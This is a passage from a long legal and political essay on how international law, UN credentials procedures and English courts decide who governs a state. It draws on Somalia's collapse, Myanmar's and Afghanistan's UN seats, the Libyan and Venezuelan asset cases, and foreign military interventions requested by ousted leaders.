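Courts have continued to use the decision. ICLR's *Republic of Somalia v Woodhouse Drake & Carey (Suisse) SA*, which records its later use, shows that a court applied Hobhouse's reasoning in a 1998 dispute between Sierra Leone's telephone company and Barclays Bank, and that the Court of Appeal approved it in litigation over Kuwaiti aircraft. Judges were still citing it in 2023, in the dispute over who controls the Venezuelan central bank's assets in London.

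### Fallen governments and new claimants

Hobhouse's most useful distinction was between a constitutional government that loses control and a newcomer that must first establish it. Before 1980, English law could avoid choosing between the two, because the British government could recognize one regime as the lawful government of a country and another as the government in fact. Hobhouse held that a state could now have only one government at a time, since the question was simply whether a government existed. Courts therefore need a rule for the period after an old government loses control and before a new one replaces it. If they give the incumbent the benefit of the doubt, at least for a while, rebels do not become the government merely by driving the president out of the capital.

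"Constitutional" in this rule does not require a democratic or even a lawful origin. Barre had come to power in a coup, and Hobhouse still called his government legitimate. The Djibouti conference revived the constitution under which Somalia had become independent, but its appointments were not constitutional, because they came from a bargain between six factions meeting abroad. No existing Somali institution had given those factions the power to choose a president. The important difference seems to have been that Barre's government, unlike Ali Mahdi's, had been the established one.

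Hobhouse did not say how long the benefit of the doubt lasts. In Barre's case it had clearly ended by March 1992, about 14 months after he fled. Unlike Qalib's cabinet, his followers still held part of the south, but even his former ambassador had stopped supporting him, and nobody in court argued that he was still the head of the government.

No faction had enough control to replace the old government, and a conference abroad could not create a new one by naming a president. Hobhouse accepted that Somalia had no government, but did not suggest that this put the Somali state in doubt.

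### Why the state was not extinct

International lawyers rely here on a presumption of continuity. Under it, an existing state keeps its status after losing control of its territory, and its constitutional government keeps its status for a time. The presumption lasted at most 14 months for Barre's government but has had no time limit for the Somali state.

One objection is that a state with no government lacks one of the things that make it a state. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen defined the state by its national legal order, and *Legality in a Collapsed State* points out that a lawless state looks like a contradiction in terms on that definition. Somalia in the early 1990s had lost its ministers, legislature, courts, police and prisons.

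Part of the answer is that lawyers had already relaxed the requirement that a state have a government. *The statehood of ‘collapsed’ states in Public International Law* (Moscoso de la Cuba, 2011) shows how by comparing Finland with the Congo. Finland declared independence from Russia after the Russian Revolution, and for a time revolutionaries drove its government out of the capital. A commission of jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that Finland did not become a state until its authorities could assert themselves throughout the country "without the assistance of foreign troops".

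The Congo would have failed that test in 1960. It had several secessionist movements and two factions that each claimed to be the lawful government, yet the UN admitted it without dissent. Moscoso de la Cuba attributes the difference to the right of colonial peoples to self-determination, much as Jackson did. Somalia became independent in the same year as the Congo, so its statehood had never depended on a working government either.

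The comparison with the Congo is limited because the Congo at least had people in office whom others could deal with. Moscoso de la Cuba gives a further reason that fits Somalia better, which is that a state becomes extinct when its essential elements disappear permanently. In 1992 nobody could know that Somalia would still have no working government five or ten years later. A rule that requires permanent loss will nearly always favor the state's survival, since someone may be about to form a government.

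In 1946, the British lawyer Robert Jennings proposed a different test, which *Legality in a Collapsed State* applies to Somalia. Jennings asked whether anyone else had acquired the state's sovereign authority, by annexing the country or in some other way. If nobody had, the lack of an independent government did not raise the question of whether the state had ceased to exist. For example, Iraq took over all of Kuwait's territory in 1990, but the Security Council treated Kuwait as a continuing state and welcomed the return of its government in 1991.

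Somalia was a harder case for Jennings's test, because for a time the UN did much of a government's work there. At its peak the UN operation had about 28,000 personnel and cost $1.5 billion a year. By February 1995 it had reopened regional courts in 10 of the country's 18 regions and was paying about 233 judges and court staff. It also helped run Mogadishu's main prison. But the Security Council described this as assistance to Somalis who were rebuilding their own institutions, and it never claimed Somalia's sovereignty for the UN. An outside body could therefore perform many of a government's functions without replacing the state or even becoming its government.

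These legal arguments don't explain why other states so readily treated Somalia as still existing when they had just declared that Yugoslavia no longer did. Carter (2000), in *International Law and State Failure*, compares the two cases and finds a "strong inertia" against declaring that a state has failed. Carter argues that other states overcome this inertia only when the declaration comes with a possible solution. In Yugoslavia, new states could divide the territory between them. On this account, other states continued to treat Somalia as a state only partly on legal grounds, and also because nobody had anything to replace it with.

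Carter's argument is persuasive about most of Somalia, but it fits Somaliland less well. Somaliland's leaders proposed a new state for the northwest from 1991 onward, and other states refused to recognize it. The African rule against secession without the parent state's consent probably explains this refusal better than a lack of solutions does. The rule put Somaliland in a particularly hard position because Somalia had no government in the 1990s that could have consented.

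Somaliland also complicates Jennings's test. Its leaders said that sovereign authority over the northwest had passed to them, and they had more control there than anyone else. Other states disagreed, so in law the authority stayed with Somalia. A transfer of sovereignty therefore depends heavily on other states accepting it, which is close to Jackson and Rosberg's view that legal standing comes from other states.

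### Rights and duties that nobody could exercise

If Somalia was still the same state, it still had the same treaties and debts. A loan to Barre's government was a loan to Somalia, so it did not lapse when Barre fled. Somalia also owed annual UN dues, whether or not it had a treasury. Under the UN Charter, a member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, whichever government ran up the arrears. In September 1999, 25 members were that far behind.

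Somalia's rights at sea are the clearest example of rights it held in name only. It had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1989, so it had internationally recognized rights over a long stretch of the Indian Ocean, but after 1991 it had nobody to enforce them. In its case against Kenya, the Republic of Somalia (2018) cited a UN estimate that about 700 foreign trawlers were fishing illegally in and around its waters in 2005. It also quoted a 2011 report in which the UN Secretary-General observed that Somalia had signed several agreements on its natural resources but could not implement or enforce them. The trawlers were breaking the law only because the waters still belonged to Somalia, which had nobody guarding them and so could not stop the fishing.

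Duties are harder to deal with than rights, because a state can lose something by failing to act. In 1979 Kenya claimed a sea border with Somalia running due east along a line of latitude, while Somalia wanted one running southeast, at an equal distance from both coasts. Kenya argued that Somalia had accepted the Kenyan line by not protesting for some 35 years. In international law, silence can count as consent when a state knows of a claim and the circumstances call for an answer.

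Somalia's lawyers replied that for much of this time the country had a civil war and no functioning government, so it was "unrealistic" to expect prompt diplomatic protests. They cited arbitrators in a dispute between Eritrea and Yemen, who had thought it might be unreasonable to hold against Eritrea the silence of an Ethiopian regime that was close to collapse.

Kenya answered that Somalia had a government until 1991 and had protested about Ethiopian incursions in 1982 and 1984, but had not objected to Kenya's claim. It added that other countries had protested during civil wars. Sudan wrote to the Security Council about a border dispute with Egypt every year from 1995 to 2005 while it was fighting rebels in the south. Kenya also argued that Somali diplomats had been able to sponsor a resolution on Mayotte, so they could presumably have written a letter about their own coast.

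The comparison with Sudan is weaker than it looks, because Sudan had a government in Khartoum throughout its war, with a foreign ministry that could decide what to protest about. Somalia had a few diplomats whose authority was in doubt. A London court would not let Qalib collect the price of a shipload of rice, so it would be strange if Somalia lost part of its sea because people like him stayed silent. Kenya's point about the years before 1991 is much stronger, because the civil war cannot excuse earlier silence.

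The International Court of Justice (2021) rejected Kenya's argument, finding that Somalia had not clearly and consistently accepted the Kenyan line. It also held that the civil war had to be taken into account, because it had deprived Somalia of a fully operational government between 1991 and 2005. The war was not the Court's only reason, since the two countries had also described the border as unsettled in a 2009 memorandum, which was hard to reconcile with Somalia having accepted Kenya's line long before. Still, the judgment suggests that a state without a government has some protection against losing its rights through silence. The Court's dates also imply that the Transitional National Government of 2000, whatever recognition it obtained, did not yet give Somalia a fully operational government.

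## Who decides which government holds the seat

No single body decides which government a state has. Foreign ministries decide whom they will deal with, the UN General Assembly decides whose delegates sit in its meetings, and national courts decide who can sue in a state's name or collect its money. None of these decisions binds the other bodies, except that courts in some countries have to follow their own foreign ministry. So in March 1992 a London judge could find that Somalia had no government, even though the Security Council had just treated a letter from Qalib as a request from Somalia.

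Russia recognized Afghanistan's Taliban government in July 2025, but Afghanistan's mission to the UN still represents the republic that the Taliban overthrew in 2021. Myanmar's ambassador to the UN is loyal to the government that the army overthrew in 2021. But the military government's representatives appeared for Myanmar in February 2022, when the International Court of Justice, the UN's own court, held hearings on whether it could hear The Gambia's genocide case against the country.

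### What foreign ministries can decide

Foreign ministries have the most freedom to choose which government to recognize. In 1950 the UN's first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, circulated a legal memorandum that called recognition "essentially a political decision", which each state makes for itself. Most ministries now avoid announcing that decision, much as Estrada recommended, but a coup or a rebel victory often leads them to take a public position. In 2011, 32 states declared that Muammar Gaddafi's regime no longer had any legitimate authority in Libya and that they would deal with the rebels' National Transitional Council. Ten years later Canada refused to recognize the Taliban, partly because they had replaced an elected government by force. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the United States could recognize an Afghan government that upheld its people's basic rights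 and did not harbor terrorists.

Neither country's condition was about control of Afghanistan, which the Taliban plainly had. A ministry can set such conditions only for its own country's relations. Canada's refusal does not stop Russia from receiving a Taliban ambassador, and neither country can decide alone who speaks for Afghanistan at the UN.

### From signature to seat

The UN's procedure starts with a signed letter and usually ends without a vote:

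1. A state's head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs credentials, which name the state's delegates to that year's session of the General Assembly.
2. The state sends them to the Secretary-General, if possible at least a week before the session opens in September.
3. The Assembly appoints a Credentials Committee of nine members, which its president proposes. By custom China, Russia and the United States always serve, and the other six places rotate.
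4. The delegates take their seats while they wait. If another member objects to a delegate, that delegate still sits provisionally, with full rights, until the Assembly decides.
5. The committee examines the credentials, usually in November or December, and reports to the Assembly.
6. The Assembly accepts or rejects the report.

In an ordinary year, the committee checks only that the right kind of official has signed. It does not check whether that official controls the country, or who actually made the decision that the official signed.

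The procedure becomes political when two people each send a letter as, for example, the foreign minister of Myanmar. Both letters go to the committee, but the Assembly's rules contain no test for choosing between them. In 1950, while two governments were claiming to represent China, the Assembly passed a resolution that gives only general guidance. Under it, members should consider such disputes in light of the Charter's purposes and principles and "the circumstances of each case". The resolution also recommends that other UN bodies take the Assembly's attitude into account, but states that this attitude does not in itself affect any member's direct relations with the state concerned.

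Other UN bodies sometimes act before the Assembly does. In the first half of 2021, a representative of the ousted civilian government spoke for Myanmar in the General Assembly, while an army representative spoke for it in the Human Rights Council. At least two international bodies then left Myanmar's seat empty until the Assembly gave them guidance.

### Why deferral favors whoever is already there

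When the committee receives two sets of credentials, it can accept one, reject both or put off the decision. It has repeatedly put off the decision on Myanmar.

Kyaw Moe Tun became Myanmar's ambassador to the UN under the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. On February 26, 2021, a few weeks after the coup, he asked other countries not to legitimize the army, and the army dismissed him the next day. On September 13, 2026, the military-backed government announced that it had revoked his status. It was also seeking legal action against him through Interpol, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026). None of this removed him, because a revocation counts at the UN only if it comes from the government of Myanmar, and the Assembly has not decided whether the generals are that government.

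The committee considered Myanmar's seat again on December 2, 2026. The military-backed government wanted to replace Kyaw Moe Tun with Aung Thurein, a former colonel whose biography it had sent to the UN in May 2021. The committee deferred the decision and Kyaw Moe Tun stayed, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). The committee's other members that year were the Bahamas, Belgium, Benin, Jamaica, Uganda and Vanuatu. A Burmese-language report by Radio Free Asia (2026) says that China and Russia back the military-appointed government and that the committee postponed the question until the following year, but it gives no reason for the delay.

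A group of 191 organizations welcomed this as a "principled decision" in a statement that appears in Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026). They argued that the UN had sent a clear message that it would not recognize the junta, and they pointed to the International Court of Justice's ruling of November 19, 2026, that Myanmar's army had committed genocide against the Rohingya. They seem to read too much into a postponement. China and Russia could accept a deferral without agreeing to any of this, and the generals can apply again next year. The deferral still helps the ambassador, who addressed the Assembly in November and will keep the seat in 2027.

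Deferral helps the incumbent because the last accepted credentials stay in effect, so the incumbent keeps the seat unless the Assembly agrees to give it to a challenger. It also suits governments that don't want to endorse either a junta or its rival.

The incumbent need not be the more democratic side. The Taliban first took Kabul in 1996 and soon held most of Afghanistan, but the committee kept deferring a decision, and Burhanuddin Rabbani's ousted government held the seat until the Taliban fell in 2001. The same thing has happened since the Taliban returned in 2021. Nasir Ahmad Faiq was still Afghanistan's representative in September 2026, although *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (Rahmati, 2026) reported that he did not address the Assembly that month. Faiq's position is weaker than Kyaw Moe Tun's because the Afghan republic has no functioning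 government left to instruct its representative, whereas Myanmar's ousted politicians have formed a National Unity Government that works with their ambassador.

The committee gives this advantage by habit, and it has broken that habit at least once. In July 1997 Cambodia's second prime minister, Hun Sen, forced out the first prime minister, Prince Norodom Ranariddh. Each side sent a delegation to New York. The committee deferred its decision, but this time it left Cambodia's seat in the Assembly empty for more than a year. The two men had led the same coalition government, so it was perhaps unclear which was the incumbent.

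The outcome also depends partly on luck. If Kyaw Moe Tun had obeyed the generals in February 2021, the sitting ambassador would have represented them, and every later deferral would have helped them. The committee also has no dispute to defer unless someone outside a government challenges its credentials, and a government could lose control of its own decisions without anyone else submitting rival credentials.

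### South Africa and the limits of the Charter

The UN Charter has no procedure for removing a member because it lacks a government. Under Article 4, a new member must be able and willing to carry out the Charter's obligations, but the UN does not repeat this test after admission. The General Assembly can suspend a member against which the Security Council has taken enforcement action, and it can expel one that persistently violates the Charter's principles. Both steps need a Security Council recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto. Even without the veto, the rules on suspension and expulsion would hardly fit a country like Somalia, because the collapse of a government does not violate the Charter's principles.

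In 1974, the General Assembly barred South Africa's delegation from taking part, even though the Security Council had failed to expel the country. South Africa's white minority government controlled its territory, and no rival had sent credentials, but most members wanted it out because of apartheid. The Assembly rejected the delegation's credentials that autumn, as it had in earlier years, when it treated the vote as a reprimand and let the delegates stay. On October 30, Britain, France and the United States vetoed South Africa's expulsion in the Security Council. On November 12, the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that this time the delegates could not take part. Members upheld his ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions.

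South Africa remained a member of the UN, but its delegates did not sit in the Assembly again until 1994, after the end of apartheid. Critics objected at the time that the Assembly had in effect suspended a member without the Security Council, which the Charter does not allow. The objection is strong because the credentials rules exist to check who represents a state, and nobody doubted who had sent the South African delegates. Supporters of the exclusion could answer that a government most South Africans could not vote for did not represent South Africa, but if the Assembly applied that argument generally, it would have to exclude many other delegations.

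### Democratic Kampuchea

In January 1979 Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge out of Phnom Penh and installed a new Cambodian government, which soon ran most of the country. The Khmer Rouge, whose rule had caused the deaths of well over a million people, now held little more than areas near the Thai border. That September both governments claimed Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. The General Assembly accepted the credentials of the Khmer Rouge government, called Democratic Kampuchea, by 71 votes to 35, with 34 abstentions.

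Members who voted for the Khmer Rouge could say that a country should not be able to invade its neighbor and choose who fills the neighbor's seat, and that their vote did not imply approval of Khmer Rouge rule. The government in Phnom Penh governed with the help of a foreign army, so it would also have struggled to meet the British requirement that a regime control its territory "of itself". Its supporters replied that the alternative was to seat people who had killed a large part of the population and no longer governed the country. Cold War alliances probably influenced many votes more than either argument did. China supported the Khmer Rouge, the Soviet Union supported Vietnam, and the United States sided with China.

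Governments decided separately from the UN whether to recognize the Khmer Rouge government. Britain withdrew its recognition in December 1979 without recognizing the new government, but the Khmer Rouge delegation kept its UN seat. In 1982 the Khmer Rouge formed a coalition with two non-communist groups, which made the delegation easier to vote for, and the delegation held the seat until 1990.

### One voice in the English courts

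In the Somali rice case the Foreign Office declined to say who governed Somalia, so the judge weighed his four factors and decided for himself. But if the British government has recognized a foreign government, English courts must treat it as one. As Lord Atkin said in 1939, "Our State cannot speak with two voices on such a matter".

The leading modern account is in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Mahmoud v Breish and Hussein* (2020). The case concerned the Libyan Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund with tens of billions of dollars, including more than $1 billion of property in England. Four men said that they were, or might turn out to be, its chairman. Each traced his appointment to a different body that had claimed to govern Libya since Gaddafi fell in 2011. Receivers had looked after fund property in England since 2015, including the fund's legal claims against international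 banks, because nobody could be sure who was entitled to give instructions.

When the parties first asked the Foreign Office for help, it replied in March 2016 that Britain recognized neither the government in Tripoli nor the one in Tobruk, and that since 1980 Britain had recognized states rather than governments. The judge called off the trial. By 2018 a UN-backed Government of National Accord (GNA) had taken office in Tripoli, and lawyers for its candidate, Ali Mahmoud, asked for a new letter. This time the Foreign Office wrote that Britain supported the GNA as one of the "legitimate executive authorities of Libya". A second letter added that Britain continued "to recognise those appointed by the GNA".

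Mahmoud's rivals had a serious argument that the Government of National Accord had never lawfully taken office and so could not appoint anyone to the fund. Under the agreement that created it, the government's one-year term would begin with a vote of confidence in the Libyan parliament, and the parliament had never passed one. The Court of Appeal refused to consider this argument because Britain had recognized the government, and an English court could not contradict that recognition.

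Mahmoud's rivals could still make other arguments from Libyan law. They told the trial judge, for example, that Mahmoud's appointment was an abuse of power, and that the trustees had named five directors when the law required seven. Those arguments concern whether the government acted lawfully, not whether it is the government. The judge considered and rejected them.

The rule is much older than the policy of 1980, and it has not always favored the constitutional side. After Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936, Britain recognized the Italians as the government in fact while still recognizing the exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, as the lawful one. An English judge held in 1937 that he could not consider the emperor's "theoretical rights". The next year the courts treated a decree of Spain's lawful government as void in Bilbao, because Britain had recognized General Franco's forces as the government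 in fact there. In both cases the courts followed ministers' statements about which side was the government in fact, and ministers had based those statements on who controlled the territory.

In 1992, Mr Justice Hobhouse treated much of the Foreign Office's correspondence as ordinary evidence. In 2020, two Foreign Office letters settled the question, with some support from Britain's other statements and its full diplomatic relations with the Government of National Accord. The Court of Appeal explained that the 1980 policy ended only the routine announcement of recognition, so ministers could still announce it if they chose. Hobhouse's factors therefore matter when ministers are silent or unclear, but they can become irrelevant once the Foreign Office states its position clearly enough in a letter.

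This gives whoever drafts the letter a lot of power. One of the rivals complained that Mahmoud's lawyers had obtained their letters after a private meeting with officials. The court saw no unfairness, since the Foreign Office knew what the letters were for and its position was already public. A broader objection is that the rule obliges judges to apply a recognition even if it violates international law, and Britain would be responsible for the result. The argument for the rule is that ministers decide foreign policy and answer to Parliament for it. If judges could disagree with them, a government might have an ambassador in London but no access to its own bank account.

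The distinction between the two kinds of argument would also matter for a government whose officials remain in office while something else in effect makes its decisions. If Britain still recognized those officials, a litigant in a British court could probably argue that a particular decree broke their country's rules on how ministers must decide. If the litigant argued instead that the ministers were no longer really the government, the court would reject the argument without examining the facts.

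### The Venezuelan gold

The gold case took the rule further, because Britain recognized Juan Guaidó, who had never governed. Venezuela's central bank keeps about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England. Nicolás Maduro's government appointed one board to run the central bank, and Guaidó, whom the opposition-led National Assembly had declared interim president, appointed another. Both boards claimed the right to give instructions about the gold.

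Britain announced in 2019 that it recognized Guaidó, but it kept up diplomatic contact with Maduro's government. In October 2020 the Court of Appeal thought Britain might be recognizing Guaidó as the rightful president and Maduro as the president in fact, as it had once recognized Haile Selassie as the rightful ruler of Ethiopia and the Italians as its rulers in fact. The Supreme Court disagreed in December 2021, holding that ministers' clear statement in favor of Guaidó was conclusive and ruled out recognizing Maduro in any capacity. Under Hobhouse's factors, Guaidó would have had a constitutional argument and the support of the British government, but little or no administrative control.

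Even so, neither side received the gold. The Supreme Court sent back the question of whether to give effect to Venezuelan court rulings that had annulled Guaidó's appointments, and in July 2022 the High Court refused to do so. That December, opposition legislators voted to end Guaidó's interim government, leaving vacant the office that Britain's 2019 statement referred to.

American forces then ousted Maduro in January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez became interim leader. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Britain to appoint ambassador to Venezuela*, various countries have since restored relations with Venezuela, even though Rodríguez has "effectively done Washington's bidding". If that journalist's judgment is even roughly right, those countries did not treat outside influence over a government's main decisions as a reason to refuse relations with it.

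In August, after two weeks of US-brokered talks, Venezuela's government and opposition agreed to seek the gold together. Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026) reports that they wanted it for reconstruction after earthquakes in June. El Universal's *Venezuela va por su oro tras mejorar relaciones con Reino Unido* (2026) reports that the British government welcomed the agreement. On September 15, Britain also announced that it would send an ambassador to Caracas. It said the move was part of its relations with the Venezuelan state and did not endorse Venezuela's disputed 2024 election or any political faction, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Britain upgrades diplomatic relations with Venezuela, appoints ambassador*.

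In late October Rodríguez demanded that the Bank of England return the gold immediately and called keeping it a "robbery", according to Perfil's *Venezuela exigió al Banco de Inglaterra la devolución inmediata de sus reservas* (2026). A month later Venezuela's ruling party announced that a senior British official would visit within days to work on releasing the gold, according to La Verdad's *Alto funcionario británico vendrá al país en los "próximos días"* (2026). As of November 29 a court decision still prevented Venezuela from getting the gold, Rojas (2026) reported in *Alto funcionario británico vendrá por asunto del oro*.

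Britain has thus returned to roughly its 1980 position. If the two sides fell out and went back to court, a judge might find no clear statement about who governs Venezuela now and have to use the 1992 approach. Under that approach, Rodríguez would presumably do well on control of the country and on dealings with the British government. The joint claim may make a ruling unnecessary, since the case arose only because two boards gave the Bank of England different instructions.

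### Control, constitution or votes

Most arguments about who should hold a state's title come down to effective control, constitutional origin or a democratic mandate.

The traditional test of a government is whether it controls the country. The test is practical, because only the people in charge can issue passports, protect embassies and keep the state's promises. It also spares foreign governments from judging another country's politics. But it rewards whoever wins by force, and in a civil war like Myanmar's, it may be unclear who passes.

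A constitutional test would deny coup leaders that reward. But many established governments began with a coup or a revolution, as Siad Barre's did, and dictators write constitutions too. Foreigners may also be bad at applying another country's constitution. The Libyan vote of confidence is an awkward case, since a strict reading might have left the country with no lawful executive.

The democratic test has become more influential since the Cold War, especially when coup leaders overthrow an elected president. During the 1990s, other states continued to support the elected presidents of Haiti and Sierra Leone, and even accepted their requests for foreign troops. But few governments apply the test consistently, and many UN members could not pass it themselves. An election also becomes a weaker basis for recognition as time passes. Myanmar's ambassador relies on one held in November 2020, for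 a parliament with a five-year term.

Talmon (1999), in *Who is a legitimate government in exile?*, tried to find out which tests states actually use. About 75 groups in exile had called themselves governments since the start of the 20th century, and other states had recognized more than half of them as such. Talmon compared these groups, asking first what made a group a government at all and then what made it a legitimate one.

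The basic criterion is that the exiles must have a state to govern. This rules out several well-known claimants. The Dalai Lama's administration does not meet it because other states regard Tibet as part of China, and recognizing a government of Tibet would imply that Tibet is independent. The exiled Basque and Catalan governments did not meet it because their regions were parts of Spain. Occupation by a foreign army does not end a state, so Kuwait's government met the criterion easily in 1990. A liberation movement can sometimes meet it too. Talmon argues that a movement that properly represents a people with a right to self-determination may be able to proclaim their state from exile.

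The recognized exiles include the elected presidents of Haiti and Sierra Leone, but also Kuwait's ruling family and the Cambodian coalition that contained the Khmer Rouge. Other states did not recognize the emir of Qatar whom his son deposed in 1995, or the Hutu government that fled Rwanda in 1994. So having been elected helps a government keep recognition but is not essential. Kuwait and Cambodia suggest that losing power to a foreign invader can help just as much, while an unelected ruler overthrown by a relative or a domestic rebel army has much less protection. There are only six or seven cases, and political interests could explain some of them equally well.

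Some lawyers doubt that recognition can follow clear criteria. Talmon quotes one who thought such criteria "almost impossible" because each recognizing government decides for itself. Talmon answers that recognition can mean two things. A state may simply be announcing whom it wants to deal with, which it can decide for itself. But if it recognizes a group *as* the legitimate government of a country, it expresses an opinion on the group's legal status, and international law limits such opinions. Switzerland, for example, had recognized the German puppet state of Slovakia, so it could not recognize the Czechoslovak government in exile until it withdrew that recognition in February 1945.

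This shows that states feel some duty to be consistent, but not that they all apply the same test. Deriving the criteria from states' past choices also risks circular reasoning. If governments recognized their allies and then described them as legitimate, whatever those allies had in common would look like legal criteria.

### Should the Assembly decide openly?

Another proposal would take the question of legitimacy out of the credentials process. When it is unclear who governs a country, the General Assembly would pass a resolution stating which authority it regards as the government and recommending that states and international organizations take this into account. UN officials insist that checking credentials is procedural, but other bodies treat the result as guidance because they have nothing better. A resolution would at least give them the Assembly's view, which deferring a decision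 on credentials does not. The proposal has precedents. After the 1991 coup in Haiti, the Assembly demanded the immediate restoration of "the legitimate government of President Jean-Bertrand Aristide".

The Assembly could only recommend, so foreign ministries and courts could still disagree. Members would also have to agree on a test, or at least on an answer, and they often defer the decision because they cannot agree. Haiti was relatively easy, because soldiers with little foreign support had just overthrown an elected president. Afghanistan would be much harder. Most governments do not want to call the Taliban legitimate, but aid agencies have to work with them, and a resolution against them could make that more difficult. Mexico's old complaint would also apply, since the Assembly would be judging a member's internal affairs, and many of the governments in it would themselves have taken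 power by force.

Supporters of an open procedure can reply that the Assembly already makes such judgments without giving reasons, and that a public text would be easier to criticize and correct. This is persuasive for cases like Myanmar, where 191 organizations mistook a postponement for a decision. It is less persuasive for Kampuchea, because in 1979 members who detested the Khmer Rouge could vote for its credentials and say they had only checked its paperwork. Under an open procedure, they might have had to declare the Khmer Rouge the legitimate government of Cambodia.

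## What a recognized title still provides

Rival claimants compete for recognition because it carries legal powers. A recognized government can invite foreign troops, sign treaties, receive aid, borrow, sell natural resources, issue valid orders at home and vote in international organizations, and it can use some of these powers without controlling any territory. Somalia's governments since 2000 have tried to use all of them while holding only part of the country, and at times only a few districts of the capital.

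### Inviting foreign troops

Under international law, a foreign army may enter a country at the request of its government but not of rebels. Lawyers traditionally treated the side with effective control as the government. Since the 1990s, though, other states have accepted invitations from several leaders who had lost control.

Soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991. He appealed for help from exile, and in July 1994 the UN Security Council authorized a multinational force to remove the military leaders. American troops landed in September and Aristide returned in October. In Sierra Leone, soldiers overthrew President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah in May 1997. He asked Nigeria for help, and a Nigerian-led West African force retook the capital in February 1998. The Council had not authorized the attack, but it had condemned the coup and imposed sanctions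 on the junta, and it welcomed the result.

In Yemen, Houthi rebels took the capital, and President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi fled south. In March 2015 he asked the Gulf states for military help, and a Saudi-led coalition began bombing. The Council did not authorize the bombing either, but it condemned the Houthi takeover in February and reaffirmed Hadi's legitimacy in April.

Lawyers often put Mali in the same group, although it fits less well. Soldiers overthrew its president in March 2012, and he resigned the next month. His interim successor, Dioncounda Traoré, asked France in January 2013 to stop Islamist fighters advancing from the north. The government had lost control of more than half the country, but Traoré was in the capital and had taken office under the constitution. Mali is therefore evidence that a weak government can invite foreign troops, but not much evidence about whether an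 exiled one can.

Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv in February 2014 after months of protests, and parliament voted to remove him. On March 3, Russia's ambassador showed the Security Council a letter in which Yanukovych asked for Russian troops to restore order. By then Russian forces were already taking over Crimea. Most other governments rejected the letter as a legal basis for the takeover.

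| | Position of the leader who asked | Collective support beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Haiti, 1994** | In exile | The Council authorized the force | Aristide returned to office |
| **Sierra Leone, 1998** | In exile | The Council and the OAU had condemned the coup | Kabbah returned to office |
| **Mali, 2013** | In the capital, without the north | The Council had authorized an African force | French troops retook the main northern towns |
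| **Yemen, 2015** | Driven from the capital | The Council had condemned the Houthi takeover | The Houthis kept the capital |
| **Ukraine, 2014** | In Russia | None | Russia annexed Crimea |

Control doesn't explain why Yanukovych's invitation was rejected and the others were accepted, because Aristide and Kabbah had no more of it than he did. Elections don't explain it either, since Yanukovych won a 2010 election that international observers considered fair, while Hadi was the only candidate in 2012. Russia even had a respectable constitutional argument, because only 328 of Ukraine's 450 deputies voted to remove Yanukovych, ten fewer than the constitution required for an impeachment.

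The clearest difference is that the Security Council had taken the inviting government's side before foreign troops went in, while Yanukovych's main supporter was the country that wanted to send troops. An invitation seems to require that other states also accept the person making it, because otherwise any state could choose a friendly exile and invade at that exile's request. Russia's case was also weaker because the new leaders in Kyiv controlled most of Ukraine, and because Russia used its troops to annex territory, which Yanukovych's letter had not offered.

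Collective acceptance depends on the great powers, since any permanent member of the Council can block a resolution against a coup it favors, and five cases cannot rule out a purely political explanation. But acceptance in these cases did not simply depend on whether the intervening government was democratic. Nigeria was under a military dictator, Sani Abacha, when it restored Sierra Leone's elected president.

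An invitation to intervene that other states accept as valid also does not guarantee that foreign forces will come or that they will win. Aristide waited three years to return to power in Haiti. Hadi gave up Yemen's presidency in 2022 without having regained his capital.

The Security Council can also limit a recognized government's right to ask for help, by making it unlawful for other states to send weapons. By December 2006, Somalia's Transitional Federal Government held only the town of Baidoa, and Ethiopia sent troops to rescue the government from an Islamist movement. Security Council Report's *Anatomy of a Sanctions Regime* describes this as an apparent breach of the arms embargo the Council had placed on the whole country in 1992. UN monitors had already listed Ethiopia, Uganda and Yemen as violating the embargo by supporting the government, alongside the countries that were arming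 its enemies.

### Letting in foreign navies

The same Somali government had more success at sea. In 2008, pirates attacked more than 100 ships off Somalia. Any navy may seize pirates on the high seas, but not in another country's territorial waters, so pirates could escape by heading for the Somali coast. In February 2008, the transitional government wrote to the Security Council agreeing to foreign help. In June the Council authorized states that were cooperating with the government to pursue pirates into Somali waters, and in December it extended the authorization to operations on land. In May 2012, helicopters from a European Union naval force destroyed pirate equipment on a Somali beach.

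The government could not patrol its own harbors, but it had a real say over who could patrol its sea. The Council was using powers that do not depend on a government's consent, yet it stated that it was acting only after receiving this government's consent, and that the authorization set no precedent for other coasts. Some members would probably not have voted for it otherwise, so the consent was more than a courtesy.

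It had less say over what the navies did there. The authorization covered piracy and armed robbery, so it did not let the navies arrest the foreign trawlers taking Somalia's fish.

A government can also use its title to send outsiders away. The UN closed its political mission in Somalia on October 31, 2026, because the government had requested the closure in 2024, according to *UN political mission ends in Somalia with no agreed replacement* (2026), an AP report published by Garowe Online. Opposition figures worried that the country was losing its main mediator during a dispute over whether the president could stay in office.

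### Signing treaties

On April 7, 2009, Somalia's planning minister signed a memorandum with Kenya's foreign minister in Nairobi. The two countries disagreed about their sea border, and both wanted a UN commission to consider their claims to the seabed far from shore. The commission does not normally examine claims in a disputed area unless every state involved agrees. In the memorandum, which a Norwegian diplomat had drafted, each country promised not to object to the other's claim.

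At that point the Transitional Federal Government was weaker than in 2006. It had lost Baidoa and held only parts of Mogadishu, with the help of African Union troops. In August its parliament rejected the memorandum, and in October its prime minister asked the UN to treat it as "non-actionable".

In 2014, Somalia took Kenya to the International Court of Justice over their border. Kenya argued that the Court could not hear the case because the memorandum required the two countries to wait for the commission and then negotiate. Somalia replied that the memorandum had never been binding, because the minister had no authority to commit the country and parliament had not ratified it.

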